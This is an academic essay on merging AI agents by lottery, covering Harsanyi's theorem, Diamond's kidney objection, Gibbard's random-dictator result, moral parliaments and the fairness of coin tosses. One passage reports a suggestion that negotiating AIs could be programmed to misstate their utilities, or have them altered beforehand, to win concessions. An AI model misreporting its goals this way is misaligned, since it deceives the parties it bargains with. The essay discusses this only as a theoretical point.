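A similar scheme exists for moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes a 2009 proposal by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, in which each theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) favour proportional chances voting, in which the delegates negotiate and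 then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A faction with 10% of the delegates can secure a 10% chance for its favourite option, so even a large majority has a reason to offer that faction something it prefers to the 10% chance.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie. She gives 30% to a theory that also counts the welfare of pigs but not of clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that forbids pork. If each theory's delegates simply voted for their favourite, the pie would have a 40% chance of being chosen. But the delegates of the other three theories strongly object to the pie, and nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on the curry.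 They avoid the usual term "random dictator" because the winning ballot may already be for a compromise.

In Newberry and Ord's proposal, the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This stops an option that almost everyone rejects from winning by luck. The deception works only because the delegates are imaginary, and two AIs that inspected the plan for their merger would discover it. The proposal also fails when no compromise exists. If 51 delegates want paperclips and 49 want staples, the staple side gets nothing, as it would from a weighted sum.

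Newberry and Ord also see it as an advantage that the parliament could choose compromises that would not maximize any weighted sum, those below the straight line between two extreme options. With two theories and a real lottery, delegates who maximize expected value would not agree to these compromises, because the lottery between the extremes lies on that line and any compromise that both sides prefer to the lottery must lie above it.

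When a resource is divisible, the parties may be able to split it instead. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant consider dividing donations between charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in a similar way. Alice and Bob could likewise each take half of the cakes, but they would have to divide them before the merger or bind the merged agent to the split, because no weights would make that agent prefer it.

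In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) turned the fallback idea into a voting method that needs no separate negotiation. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100, and each rating is a conditional promise to approve the option. A voter who rates an option 13 approves of it if fewer than 13% of voters do not approve of it. Once all approvals are settled, one ballot is drawn at random. The winner is the option with the most approval overall among those that voter approves.

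If everyone gives a compromise a positive rating, everyone approves of it and it wins for certain. If too many voters refuse to compromise, the others' offers to do so lapse, and each voter's share of the winning probability can go to their own favourite. Voters can therefore offer to compromise without others taking advantage of them.

Heitzig and Simmons tested the method on more than 2.5 million simulated group decisions. On a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for the favourite, satisfaction averaged about 61% under their method, 57% under a plain random ballot and 67% under four common majority methods. The likeliest option had an average chance of about 65%, so many decisions still depended on luck. The amount of luck left in a merger would depend on how often the agents can find a good compromise, and we can't learn that from simulated voters.

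### What a random dictator gains in truthfulness

Agents that use a coin over weights need to know one another's utilities, which gives them a reason to lie. Suppose A and B can sell the prize for a utility of 0.7 each, and the disagreement point is (0.3, 0.3). If both are honest, the Nash solution is the sale. If A pretends that the sale is worth only 0.4 to it, the Nash solution becomes a lottery that compensates A with about a 20% chance of getting the prize outright, with the sale otherwise. A's true expected utility rises from 0.70 to 0.76, while B's falls from 0.70 to 0.56.

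Drawing a random ballot removes the temptation to misreport preferences. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes a scheme in which all voters put their ballots into a hat, someone draws one, and the first choice on that ballot wins. A ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and then the voter does best to have named their true favourite. The scheme is therefore strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences.

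Gibbard proved that very few schemes are strategy-proof. If voters rank the options without ties, every strategy-proof scheme is a lottery over simpler schemes, and in each of these either a single voter controls the result or only two fixed options can win. If there are also at least three options, and the scheme never chooses one that everyone ranks below another, it must be a lottery over dictators, and only the odds can vary. Gibbard regarded this as bad news, and introduced the hat as one of several "unattractive examples".

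Drawing a dictator from a hat is unattractive because it ignores compromises. Gibbard also proved that if a strategy-proof scheme with at least three options always gives a result that is Pareto optimal ex ante, one voter must be an outright dictator, so the scheme can't be fair to both sides. The proof uses an option like the sale. Suppose one voter has a chance a of being dictator, and all the others share a different favourite. If each side's favourite is worth 1 to that side and 0 to the other, the lottery is worth a to the first voter and 1 − a to each of the others. They all prefer a compromise that is worth more to them than the lottery, but a random dictator never chooses it because it is nobody's first choice. In the case of the sale, a is 1/2 and the compromise is worth 0.7 to each side.

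Negotiating before the draw makes compromise possible again, but it also brings back the incentive to bluff. In the discussion of Dai's 2010 proposal, a commenter suggested that someone who wants 6 units of something could program their AI to want 12, then have it accept 6 in return for concessions elsewhere. Dai replied that negotiating AIs would have to deal with this problem anyway. AIs that could read one another's utility functions would detect a simple lie, but they or their makers could still alter those functions before the negotiation began. They would have no reason to do this in a draw without negotiation, because an AI with an altered goal would pursue that goal if it won.

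Gibbard's theorem assumes rankings without ties, but all-or-nothing goals produce many ties. Dai's staple AI, for example, is indifferent between all the outcomes that contain too few staples. Gibbard noted that a dictator can be followed by a "prime henchman", who chooses among the dictator's favourites, and that this arrangement is also strategy-proof. The henchman serves the same purpose as the tie-breaking rule in the construction above. The agents could draw the order of dictators at random and would still gain nothing by lying. However, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of truthfulness, so a random order of dictators must sometimes be inefficient.

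These problems don't arise in the simple prize case, where the only serious options are to give the prize to A or to B. A draw between them is both truthful and Pareto optimal ex ante, since Gibbard's impossibility result applies only when there are at least three options. The agents still have to agree on the odds, which depend on the disagreement point, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its chances in a fight.

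## What is Diamond's objection, and how did Harsanyi answer it?

Two agents merge by coin toss because each could refuse a deal that gave its goal no chance of winning. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that a government should sometimes toss a coin even when nobody has the power to refuse. He made the argument in a two-page comment on Harsanyi's theorem, as an objection to the premise that a group should maximize expected utility.

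### One kidney and two patients

A government has one unit of a good that it can't divide, such as a kidney, and two people, A and B, with equal claims to it. Each has utility 1 with the good and 0 without it. This is the prize case again, except that neither person can walk away. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, a set of lecture slides, compares three policies:

| | Give it to A | Give it to B | Toss a fair coin |
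|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected utility | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B's expected utility | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sums are equal, so a government that weights both people equally and adds up their utilities has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the toss was clearly better than giving the good to A, because it gives B a "fair shake".

The problem doesn't come from the adding. Any government whose preferences satisfy the independence axiom ends up in the same position. Write a for giving the good to A, b for giving it to B, and ~ for "is exactly as good as". Then:

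1. b ~ a, because the claims are equal.
2. ½b + ½a ~ ½a + ½a, by the independence axiom, because both sides mix in a in the same proportion.
3. ½b + ½a ~ a, because an even lottery between a and a is just a.

The left side of the last line is the coin toss. The same steps work for any odds, so the government must also regard a coin that favours A by 99 to 1 as no worse than a fair one.

The axiom can seem harmless outside cases like this. Segal's slides start with a survey. One statement is that if you have a free ticket to Hawaii and two children who both want to go, tossing a coin between them is a good idea. Another concerns a game show that lets you choose between two coin tosses. In both, you win whatever is in a locked box on tails. On heads, a charity gives $1 million to schools, in Northchester county for one toss and in Southchester for the other. The statement says that if you don't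 care which county gets the money, you shouldn't care which toss you get.

It is easy to agree with both, but suppose the box holds $1 million for Northchester's schools. The first toss then gives Northchester the money for certain, and the second is a fair lottery between the counties. Someone who is indifferent between the tosses whatever the box contains must think the fair lottery is no better than giving Northchester the money for certain. The same reasoning applies to the children and the ticket, so tossing a coin between the children adds no value either.

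### What each side denies

The dispute is about four claims that cannot all be true:

- It is equally good for A or B to get the good.
- The government's preferences should satisfy the independence axiom.
- A fair toss is better than giving the good to A outright.
- "A gets the good" is the same result whether A won a toss or the government simply picked A.

Diamond rejected the independence axiom for governments but not for individuals. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, agree with him. They report that Diamond and, in 1970, Amartya Sen both objected that the axiom considers only final states and ignores the process of choosing. Harsanyi kept the axiom and denied that the toss is better. The philosopher John Broome wanted to keep both the axiom and the value of the toss, by counting fairness as part of how well people fare. On this view, A's getting the good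 through a toss is a different result from A's getting it without one.

The Pareto conditions don't rank these two options, because A prefers getting the good outright and B prefers the toss. Diamond could therefore accept that the government should be indifferent whenever everyone else is, and still reject Harsanyi's conclusion.

A concern for equal results wouldn't help Diamond. Whether the government tosses a coin or not, one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, separates the two kinds of equality by adding a lottery in which A and B share the same fate:

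| Lottery | Heads (A, B) | Tails (A, B) | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins for certain | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The coin picks the winner | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Both win or both lose | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Harsanyi's sum is the same for all three lotteries. Someone who looks only at results would rank a certain win for A equal to a toss for the winner, and someone who looks only at prospects would rank that toss equal to a shared fate. Yet many people would rank the shared fate highest and a certain win for A lowest. Broome pointed out the appeal of the shared fate, in which nobody does worse than anybody else. Preferring it to the toss for the winner departs further from Harsanyi than Diamond did, because it violates Pareto indifference when A and B are each indifferent between those two lotteries.

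In Diamond's example, giving people a fair chance doesn't reduce the total, but in public policy it sometimes does. Fleurbaey discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people will pay much more to rescue identified victims than to prevent deaths among people nobody can name yet. Suppose ten trapped miners each have a 50% risk of dying, and 990 other people each have a 1% risk. A government can afford either to reduce each miner's risk to 40% or to reduce everyone else's to about 0.9%. Either policy saves one life on average. A government that cares about equal chances will help the miners, because that makes the risks less unequal, even if the other policy would save slightly more lives on average.

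### Harsanyi's defence of the axiom

Diamond and Sen had allowed that the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom, might hold for individual choices but not for social ones. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he saw no grounds for giving welfare economists "a Special Exemption from Bayesian Rationality", a phrase from his article's subtitle that refers to maximizing expected utility. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, went further and called the requirements of rationality "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions.

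Under the sure-thing principle, a decision-maker comparing two options can ignore any event in which they have the same result. One option is to give a good to A, and the other is to toss a coin for it. If the coin lands heads, A gets the good, as A would have without the toss. If it lands tails, B gets it instead, which is equally good. The toss is no better in either case, so Harsanyi could fairly ask how it could be better overall.

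Diamond's side has to answer that the coin toss's extra value comes from the combination. B's getting the good on tails makes up for A's getting it on heads, even though only one of these will happen. This kind of answer is usually weak for a single person's choices. Epstein and Segal discuss someone who likes a bottle of red wine and a steak equally. That person might well prefer some of each, because the wine goes with the steak. But a lottery never delivers both, so a chance of wine can't make the steak taste better. With two people, however, A and B both have a chance before the toss. The two sides disagree about whether those chances matter morally or only the results do, and calling the axiom a requirement of rationality doesn't settle that disagreement.

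Harsanyi also advised anyone who found the sum of utilities insufficiently egalitarian to give up the individualistic premise, which ties social welfare to the utilities of individuals, and keep the rules of rational choice. But he thought giving up that premise would have a serious drawback, because equality would then often take priority over people's welfare.

Segal summarizes two more of Harsanyi's replies. First, a lottery doesn't produce equality, because the final allocation is still 1 and 0. Second, an official who flips a coin to avoid choosing who lives is still making the choice, because nobody forces the official to obey the coin.

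Harsanyi could accept that lotteries have other benefits, which a utilitarian can count as good effects. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who had helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because nothing else would guard against "partiality and oppression". A lottery also spares officials from ranking patients by age, family or contribution to society. If officials take bribes or prefer their friends, tossing a coin may well lead to a higher sum of utilities. Diamond assumes there are no such effects in his example, so the only question left is whether the chance has value apart from them.

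### The lottery of birth

In his other main reply, Harsanyi accepted for the sake of argument that chances matter, but argued that a government would still have no need to create them. Accidents of birth and life history have already distributed advantages at random, and a coin tossed by a bureaucrat is no fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If A gets the kidney because of a trait A was born with, B had a chance of being born with that trait too.

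One of Harsanyi's examples concerns genes, which influence people's abilities. Suppose a government could use genetic engineering to redistribute everyone's genes at random. Few people think this would be morally better than leaving the genes where they are, but it should be if a fair lottery improves on an arbitrary allocation.

Epstein and Segal answer that a lottery is better only when society is indifferent between the results. In their example, people before birth have names but no genes. Society doesn't care which name gets which genes, although each person does, so a random allocation is best, and nature carries it out. After birth, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, because they have already had their chance, and a second lottery could even make things worse. The same reasoning answers the objection that anyone who values a fair toss should keep tossing forever.

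Sen (1977), in *Non-Linear Social Welfare Functions*, called Harsanyi's criticism "interesting and important" but continued to disagree. According to Epstein and Segal, Sen pointed out that a utilitarian would be indifferent to the reshuffling of genes. It would leave the same number of people with each set of genes, and therefore the same total utility. So if the example shows that reshuffling is wrong, it also counts against Harsanyi's own theory.

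Epstein and Segal add a case in which surgeons can swap organs between people without cost or risk, and someone's organ fails. Society can leave the burden with that person, or choose someone at random and force them to exchange organs. Either way one person has a failed organ, so a utilitarian is indifferent. On Epstein and Segal's view the forced exchange is worse, because the organ failure was already a lottery, which the sick person lost. The verdict is surely right, but it supports their theory less than it seems to, because most people would object to the exchange on the grounds that a person's organs are their own, whatever chances anyone had beforehand.

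The draft is a harder case for Epstein and Segal. Two people are alike except that one has green eyes and the other blue, and one of them must go to war. Is a coin toss better than a rule to draft whoever has green eyes, given that the rule is itself a lottery when seen from before birth? They reply that a coin toss is better if society is still indifferent about which of the two to draft. But if society has long had the rule and respects it, they say, it is no longer indifferent and should draft the person with green eyes.

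Their theory leaves open when to start counting chances and how much each person's claim weighs at that point, so it doesn't determine which description is correct. This protects it from Harsanyi's examples, but a government can't use the theory alone to decide whether A and B still have equal claims to the kidney. If the counting starts before birth, almost any rule could pass as a fair lottery. If it starts today, Epstein and Segal need another reason to leave the genes alone.

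Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, offers a reason to prefer the bureaucrat's coin. Losers deserve an explanation, and a good one is that they could easily have won. The loser of a coin toss can be told this, because a slightly different toss would have changed the result. Now suppose an official gives a scarce good to whichever of two people was conceived on an even date. Exactly one of them was, but nobody knows which until the official runs a test, so everyone regards the chances as equal, as with a coin. Yet the loser could not easily have won, because if their parents had conceived on a different day, a different sperm would almost certainly have fertilized the egg, producing a genetically different person.

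Accidents of life history raise a similar difficulty. Spiekermann imagines two 50-year-olds competing for a good, which an official awards by comparing the lottery numbers that once determined where they went to university. The original draw was fair, but a different number would have sent the loser to another city, where they would have had different friends and perhaps a different marriage. The person who emerged from that life might have little in common with the loser, so it isn't much comfort to tell the loser "you could easily have won."

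This answers Harsanyi's question without relying on the odds, which are the same for the coin and the conception dates. It will persuade only someone who already thinks the loser is owed such an explanation. Harsanyi's postulates for rational policy include probabilistic equivalence, under which two lotteries are equally good if they have the same results at the same probabilities, whatever device produces them.

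### Broome on claims

Broome explains why chances matter to fairness by starting from claims, which are reasons for giving a good to a particular person. Fairness, on his account, requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Two people with equal claims to a cake should each get half, but a kidney can't be divided, so some unfairness is inevitable. A lottery still gives each person an equal chance of the good in place of an equal share, which Broome (1990) called "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".

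On this account a lottery is a partial remedy. Giving the kidney to A satisfies A's claim completely and does nothing for B's, which is just as strong. Tossing a coin does something for both claims, although the loser still has a complaint. If the government could find a second kidney, giving one to each would be fairer than a lottery.

The account also covers unequal claims. If A's claim is twice as strong as B's, Broome's principle suggests chances of 2/3 and 1/3. As Spiekermann notes, other philosophers think a lottery is appropriate only for breaking an exact tie. But exact ties are rare, so under that view a small difference in claims would usually decide who gets the good, as a small difference in delivery chances decided the outcome for Alice and Bob. With proportional chances, a small difference in claims would barely change each person's chance. However, the good would sometimes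 go to the person with the weaker claim, so a lottery is right only when fairness outweighs that loss.

In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning doubts that a chance at a good can stand in for the good at all. In Henning's example, there are several hungry people and one can of food. Someone gives everyone a can opener and then allocates the can. Under this procedure, everyone should want an opener. But those who don't get the can are no better off than if the winner had received the can and an opener together, and offering them their openers as partial satisfaction would be a bad joke.

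Henning thinks chances are similar. Suppose a rescuer can save only you or one other person, and will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. You don't know whose name it is, and think yours just as likely as the other. You have no reason to prefer the coin, because your prospect of survival is the same either way. If the coin gave you an extra benefit on top of that prospect, it could be rational to choose it even when the paper was slightly more likely to have your name on it. Henning regards adding such a benefit as counting the same thing twice.

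A past chance also seems to be worth nothing to the loser. If you lost the toss and the authorities offered to annul it and hold another with worse odds for you, you would accept at once. You wouldn't complain that annulling the first toss had deprived you of a 50% chance.

These examples are convincing against the idea that a chance is a benefit in addition to the prospect it gives. A defender of lotteries can claim instead that people are entitled to equal chances, but Henning objects that this assumes what the defender set out to explain. Henning accepts the use of lotteries but denies that morality requires one. Diamond's objection needs only the weaker claim that the toss is better than an outright gift to A. Diamond's defenders must still explain why it is better, and surrogate satisfaction is a weak explanation.

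### Fleurbaey's sealed name

Fleurbaey defends judging by results with a series of small changes to Diamond's example, in which the two people are called Ann and Bob.

1. Ann gets the good for certain.
2. A device selects the winner, and the winner's name is written on it. If the name is Ann, nothing has changed. If it is Bob, an impartial evaluator should find that just as good.
3. The device is the same, but nobody can read the name. The evaluator reached the same judgement for either name, so being unable to read it should make no difference.
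4. A coin toss replaces the device. The toss is a physical process, and given exactly how someone throws the coin, the winner is already settled. So the coin is like the device with the unreadable name.

If every step is sound, the coin toss is no better than giving the good to Ann. Fleurbaey thinks a truly random device would make no practical difference either, since the evaluator would still know that one person wins and one loses.

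The idea behind the steps is that of an omniscient evaluator, who knows how every risk will turn out. This evaluator would know whether Ann or Bob wins, and would judge either result the same. An ordinary evaluator doesn't know the winner's name, but knows everything about the result that matters to someone impartial, and so should make the same judgement. On this view, the belief that each person has a 50% chance is an illusion that gives the loser false hope and the winner needless fear. The argument doesn't apply when Ann and Bob will either both win or both lose, because the ordinary evaluator doesn't know which will happen, and that matters even to someone impartial.

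Fleurbaey accepts that it matters how Ann was chosen. If she got the good because she is the niece of the king's butler, tossing a coin would have been better. But Diamond's example doesn't specify how the government made its choice. If an earlier coin toss picked Ann, nothing seems wrong with giving her the good now.

This last point is strong, because much of the example's appeal may come from imagining a government that plays favourites. It is also a concession, because it makes the value of a result depend on the process that led to it. Diamond can reply that the earlier toss is what makes the gift to Ann fair.

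The argument depends mostly on the step from a readable to an unreadable name, which is the inference that an evaluator who would be indifferent on learning either name should also be indifferent without learning it. This is very close to the sure-thing principle, which Diamond rejected for social choices. In Fleurbaey's formal statement of the principle, replacing the result in one possible state with another that would be equally good if it were certain never changes the value of a lottery. If a certain win for Ann and a certain win for Bob are equally good, then replacing "Bob wins on tails" with "Ann wins on tails" turns the toss into a certain win for Ann without changing its value. The omniscient evaluator is a new argument for the principle, but someone who already thinks that unrealized chances matter can say that the evaluator could know the winner without knowing whether the loser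 had a fair chance. Spiekermann would add that a name on a device already exists and could in principle be read, whereas no evidence available before a well-conducted toss could predict the result.

Fleurbaey does not sum utilities as Harsanyi does. For each possible outcome, the evaluator finds the utility level that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of those levels. Suppose the evaluator judges (1, 0) to be only as good as (0.3, 0.3). A certain win for Ann and a coin toss to pick the winner are then both worth 0.3, while the lottery in which both win or both lose is worth 0.5.

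This evaluator can override what everyone wants. If the alternative to the toss is a certain 0.4 for each person, both people prefer the toss, which gives them 0.5 in expectation, but the evaluator prefers the certain 0.4. Fleurbaey accepts this, arguing that an omniscient evaluator would know that one of the two is mistaken to want the toss. Harsanyi offered egalitarians this option in 1975, when he said they could keep expected utility and loosen the tie to individual preferences. A merged agent built this way would have the same defect as the one that maximized the sum of the square roots of Alice's and Bob's cakes.

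### Self-interest and fairness

In the prize case, A and B would each rather have the prize outright than toss for it, but each agrees to toss because the other would refuse to hand it over. Neither has to care about the other's chance. In Diamond's example, A would also rather have the good outright, and B could not prevent that. The government tosses the coin for B's sake, even though this makes A worse off, because it values the fair chance itself.

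In a merger, the Nash solution gives better odds to the agent that is more likely to win a fight. But a government that tosses a coin out of fairness gives people with equal claims equal chances, and it has no reason to favour A for being better at fighting.

Agents who want fairness may also choose a different device from self-interested ones. A name in a sealed envelope satisfies two self-interested agents if each thinks its own name is as likely as the other's, but whether it is fair may depend on who wrote the name and why. Nature's lottery does not benefit a self-interested agent that already knows it has lost, such as Dai's staple AI when paperclips are easier to make.

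Harsanyi's replies don't weaken the case for a randomized merger, because that case doesn't depend on a fair chance having any value in itself.

The two motives can also occur together. In Epstein and Segal's theory, individuals care only about their own welfare, and the preference for a lottery belongs to society. Segal contrasts this with a 2002 theory by the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, in which each person is self-interested but also has a sense of justice, which is part of why they want fair lotteries. If the agents being merged were like this, they might insist on a coin toss even when they could win without one. Dai's AIs have no such sense of justice, so if their merged agent valued a fair toss for its own sake, that preference would not have come from either of them.

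## Can an expected-utility agent prefer the fair lottery?

A randomized merger uses a coin toss once, before the merged agent exists. The original agents might prefer to build an agent that values fair chances and tosses a coin whenever it has another prize to award. A short calculation shows why this is difficult if the agent must also maximize expected utility.

### A mixture is never better than both of its parts

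Let W be the merged agent's utility function, L and M any two options, and p a probability. An expected-utility agent values the lottery between them at

W(pL + (1 − p)M) = pW(L) + (1 − p)W(M)

The right side is an average of W(L) and W(M), and an average is never higher than the larger of the two numbers. So at least one of the options is at least as good as the lottery. The same is true of lotteries with more than two outcomes. If six people want the last slice of a pie, an expected-utility agent must find at least one of them to whom giving the slice outright is at least as good as rolling a die for it.

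The independence axiom gives the result without any numbers. Suppose the agent finds L at least as good as M. By the axiom, mixing each with L in the same proportion preserves that ranking, so the agent finds pL + (1 − p)L at least as good as the lottery pL + (1 − p)M. But pL + (1 − p)L is just L, so the agent finds L at least as good as the lottery. If the agent finds M at least as good as L, the same argument works with the two swapped.

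An expected-utility agent can still gamble. If its utility is the square of its money, it prefers an even chance of $0 or $2, with an average utility of 2, to a certain $1, with a utility of 1. But it would rather have the $2 outright. It can't prefer the gamble to both of its possible results, and Dai needed that preference for the merger of the paperclip and staple AIs.

### The three-way conflict

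A designer might try to use a gap in the proof, which assumes that "A wins" is the same outcome whether or not there was a toss. The outcomes can instead be distinguished, with a and b for giving the prize to A or B outright, and a\* and b\* for A or B winning it in a fair toss. The toss is then ½a\* + ½b\*, which is not a mixture of a and b. If the merged agent's utility is 1 for a and b and 1.1 for a\* and b\*, it values the toss at 1.1, so it prefers the toss to either outright gift while still maximizing expected utility.

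Pareto indifference rules this out if the original agents care only about their own goals:

1. A gets the same utility from a\* as from a, because A has the prize in both, and the same utility from b\* as from b. This is also true of B.
2. By Pareto indifference, W(a\*) = W(a) and W(b\*) = W(b).
3. The merged agent maximizes expected utility, so it values the toss at ½W(a\*) + ½W(b\*), which equals ½W(a) + ½W(b).
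4. That average is no higher than the larger of W(a) and W(b).

A merged agent for such original agents therefore cannot simultaneously maximize expected utility, respect Pareto indifference and strictly prefer the fair lottery to both outright gifts. Adding detail to the outcomes makes no difference unless A or B cares about it. Harsanyi's theorem implies the same conclusion. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, states it for lotteries over any set of two or more alternatives, and that set can contain both a and a\*.

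Any two of the three conditions are compatible. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities satisfies expected utility and Pareto indifference. The agent with the bonus of 0.1 satisfies expected utility and prefers the toss. An agent that ranks options by the lower of A's and B's expected utilities satisfies Pareto indifference and prefers the toss, but violates the independence axiom.

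### Do A and B jointly prefer the coin?

In a 2013 comment on the forum post about Harsanyi's theorem, Dai asked why standard rationality doesn't seem to be "closed under bargaining". Two agents that satisfy the axioms can reach a bargain that no agent satisfying the axioms would strictly prefer.

Another commenter recalled proposing a solution by email in January 2011 that was in effect a randomized merger. On this view, the coin flip happens when the merged agent is created, so that agent never has to prefer a lottery to both of its possible outcomes.

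Dai conceded that this technically works but found it unsatisfying, because the original agents choose the particular lottery themselves and the AI they build doesn't embody what they jointly want. If people can satisfy their preferences only by letting a coin pick the AI, Dai argued, then those preferences violate the axioms. The commenter asked in reply whether "joint preferences" had a definition.

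Dai's conclusion holds on one natural definition of joint preference and fails on another. Suppose A and B jointly prefer one option to another when each of them prefers it. Then they don't jointly prefer the toss to giving A the prize, because A doesn't. Their joint preferences rank neither option above the other, so these preferences are incomplete, but they never violate independence. If A and B each prefer L to M, each also prefers pL + (1 − p)N to pM + (1 − p)N, so they jointly prefer the first mixture too.

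Alternatively, their joint preference could be whatever they would agree on if they had to choose. They would choose the toss over either outright gift, and an observer who treated that choice as a preference would find a violation of independence. But the agreement depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Under the Nash solution, A gets a 50% chance when the disagreement point is (0.3, 0.3) and a 65% chance when it is (0.5, 0.2), even though neither the agents' goals nor the available lotteries have changed. It seems more accurate to call this a bargain than a preference, and a bargain between two rational agents doesn't have to look like a single rational agent's choice.

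In 2025 Ngo revived Dai's side of the argument, using the example of Alice, Bob and the cakes. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to choose between an agent that favours her and one that favours him. Ngo objected that they would then not be acting as an expected-utility maximizer, which can't prefer a mixture of two options to both of them. Ngo added that Harsanyi's theorem calls for a weighted average of their utilities, not a probability distribution over weighted averages, so strictly speaking even the coin toss is not allowed.

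This objection applies only if someone has the preference that expected utility theory rules out, and nobody in the example does. Alice and Bob each accept the toss only because they prefer it to no deal, which is an ordinary expected-utility choice. Harsanyi's theorem concerns how an existing group or agent ranks lotteries, and no merged agent exists before the coin lands.

Ngo's other complaint is harder to answer. Once Alice and Bob have merged, nothing in the new agent protects each one's interests separately. They might want it to value fairness between them, but a weighted average of their utilities can't include a value that neither of them had. Ngo thinks this makes merging very risky when they can't consider every possibility in advance. Suppose that Bob wins the toss and gets a weight of 0.6, and that the kitchen later turns out to make two cakes for Alice in the time it takes to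 make one for Bob. Serving Alice now scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, against 0.6 for serving Bob, so the agent bakes only for Alice. Bob may have accepted that risk knowingly, since the advantage could just as well have been his. But if neither of them had thought of it, they didn't accept it by agreeing to even odds.

### Karni's distinction between procedures and prospects

Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, also argues that the axioms don't apply to the toss, but for a different reason. Harsanyi had individuals and society rank uncertain prospects, which are lotteries over what everyone ends up with. A fair toss has the same form, but Karni considers this a coincidence that misled both sides. People hold the toss to be fair, and he sees no reason why axioms for coping with uncertainty should also govern the choice between more and less fair procedures.

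Karni therefore makes procedures the basic options. "A gets the good", "B gets the good" and "toss a fair coin for it" are each a complete description of how a society allocates the good. The expected-utility axioms apply to lotteries over these procedures, but not to the chances inside a procedure. This requires giving up the reduction of compound lotteries, the rule that only the final probabilities matter. A lottery that picks at random between the procedures "A gets the good" and "B gets the good" gives the same final chances as the procedure "toss a fair coin for it", yet people may prefer the second.

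To explain why they would, Karni imagines people meeting to choose a lottery over procedures before their society exists. They know they will later forget which lottery they used and see only the procedure in force. The first lottery would leave them in a society that arbitrarily favours one person, while the second would leave them in a fair one.

Karni takes a similar example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has two children and one ticket to Disney World. She can toss a coin in another room and announce who gets the ticket, or toss it in front of them. The odds are the same, but the private toss looks like an arbitrary decision to the children, so she may well prefer the public one.

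In Karni's formal version of Diamond's example, a procedure gives A the good with probability α, and A's utility is √α while B's is √(1 − α). Each person would still most like to get the good for certain. But their utilities sum to 1 if either gets it for certain and to about 1.41 if a fair coin toss decides, so Harsanyi's kind of social welfare function now favours the toss.

The extra value comes entirely from the individuals. If A and B care only about getting the good and maximize expected utility, A's utility is α and B's is 1 − α, so the sum is 1 for every procedure. So Karni's distinction doesn't by itself create a reason to toss the coin.

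It does show how people might react to a randomized merger, which is the kind of lottery they would rather avoid. Chance picks between a merged agent that favours A and one that favours B, and everyone then lives with a biased agent. People who care about procedures might instead want an agent that tosses coins in front of them, while Dai's AIs would be indifferent between the two arrangements.

### Describing outcomes more finely

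Broome's solution, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), relies on distinguishing outcomes such as a and a\*. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) see "a core of truth" in this approach, but point out that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether it is possible to do so without contradiction.

Labeling outcomes with the lottery they came from can also make the axiom empty. Given any ranking of lotteries, we can assign each lottery L a number v(L) that is higher for lotteries higher in the ranking. If we label every outcome with its lottery and give each outcome from L the utility v(L), then the expected utility of L is v(L), so the ranking matches the order of expected utilities. An agent that preferred odds of exactly 73 to 27 for no reason would therefore satisfy the axiom, as would an agent with any other ranking.

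Broome raised this problem himself, for the axiom of transitivity. Mamou (2018) retells the example in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular. But Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering, and not if he has turned down Rome. If these count as two different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. If anyone can always split outcomes like this, no pattern of choices counts as intransitive.

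Broome offered two remedies. The first counts outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second allows any distinction but requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. Under either remedy, a rational agent can prefer a fair toss if fairness is a good reason to prefer it, but can't prefer odds of 73 to 27 merely as a matter of taste. Both remedies make rationality depend on judgements about what is worth caring about, which someone who thinks that rationality demands only consistency will reject.

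The philosopher James Dreier suggested a milder test of whether Maurice really cares about the difference. Maurice could show that he does by ranking pairs he can never choose between, such as mountaineering and staying at home when that means turning down Rome. Mamou answers that such a ranking is neither necessary nor sufficient to make the original choices reasonable. On Mamou's view, decision theory presupposes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, so it can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate.

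Emptiness is mainly a problem for people who explain choices afterwards. The designers of a merged agent write down its utility function in advance, which determines what the agent will do. For example, an agent with a bonus of 0.1 for a fair toss will hold one if the toss reduces the prize from 1 to 0.95, but not if it reduces the prize to 0.85.

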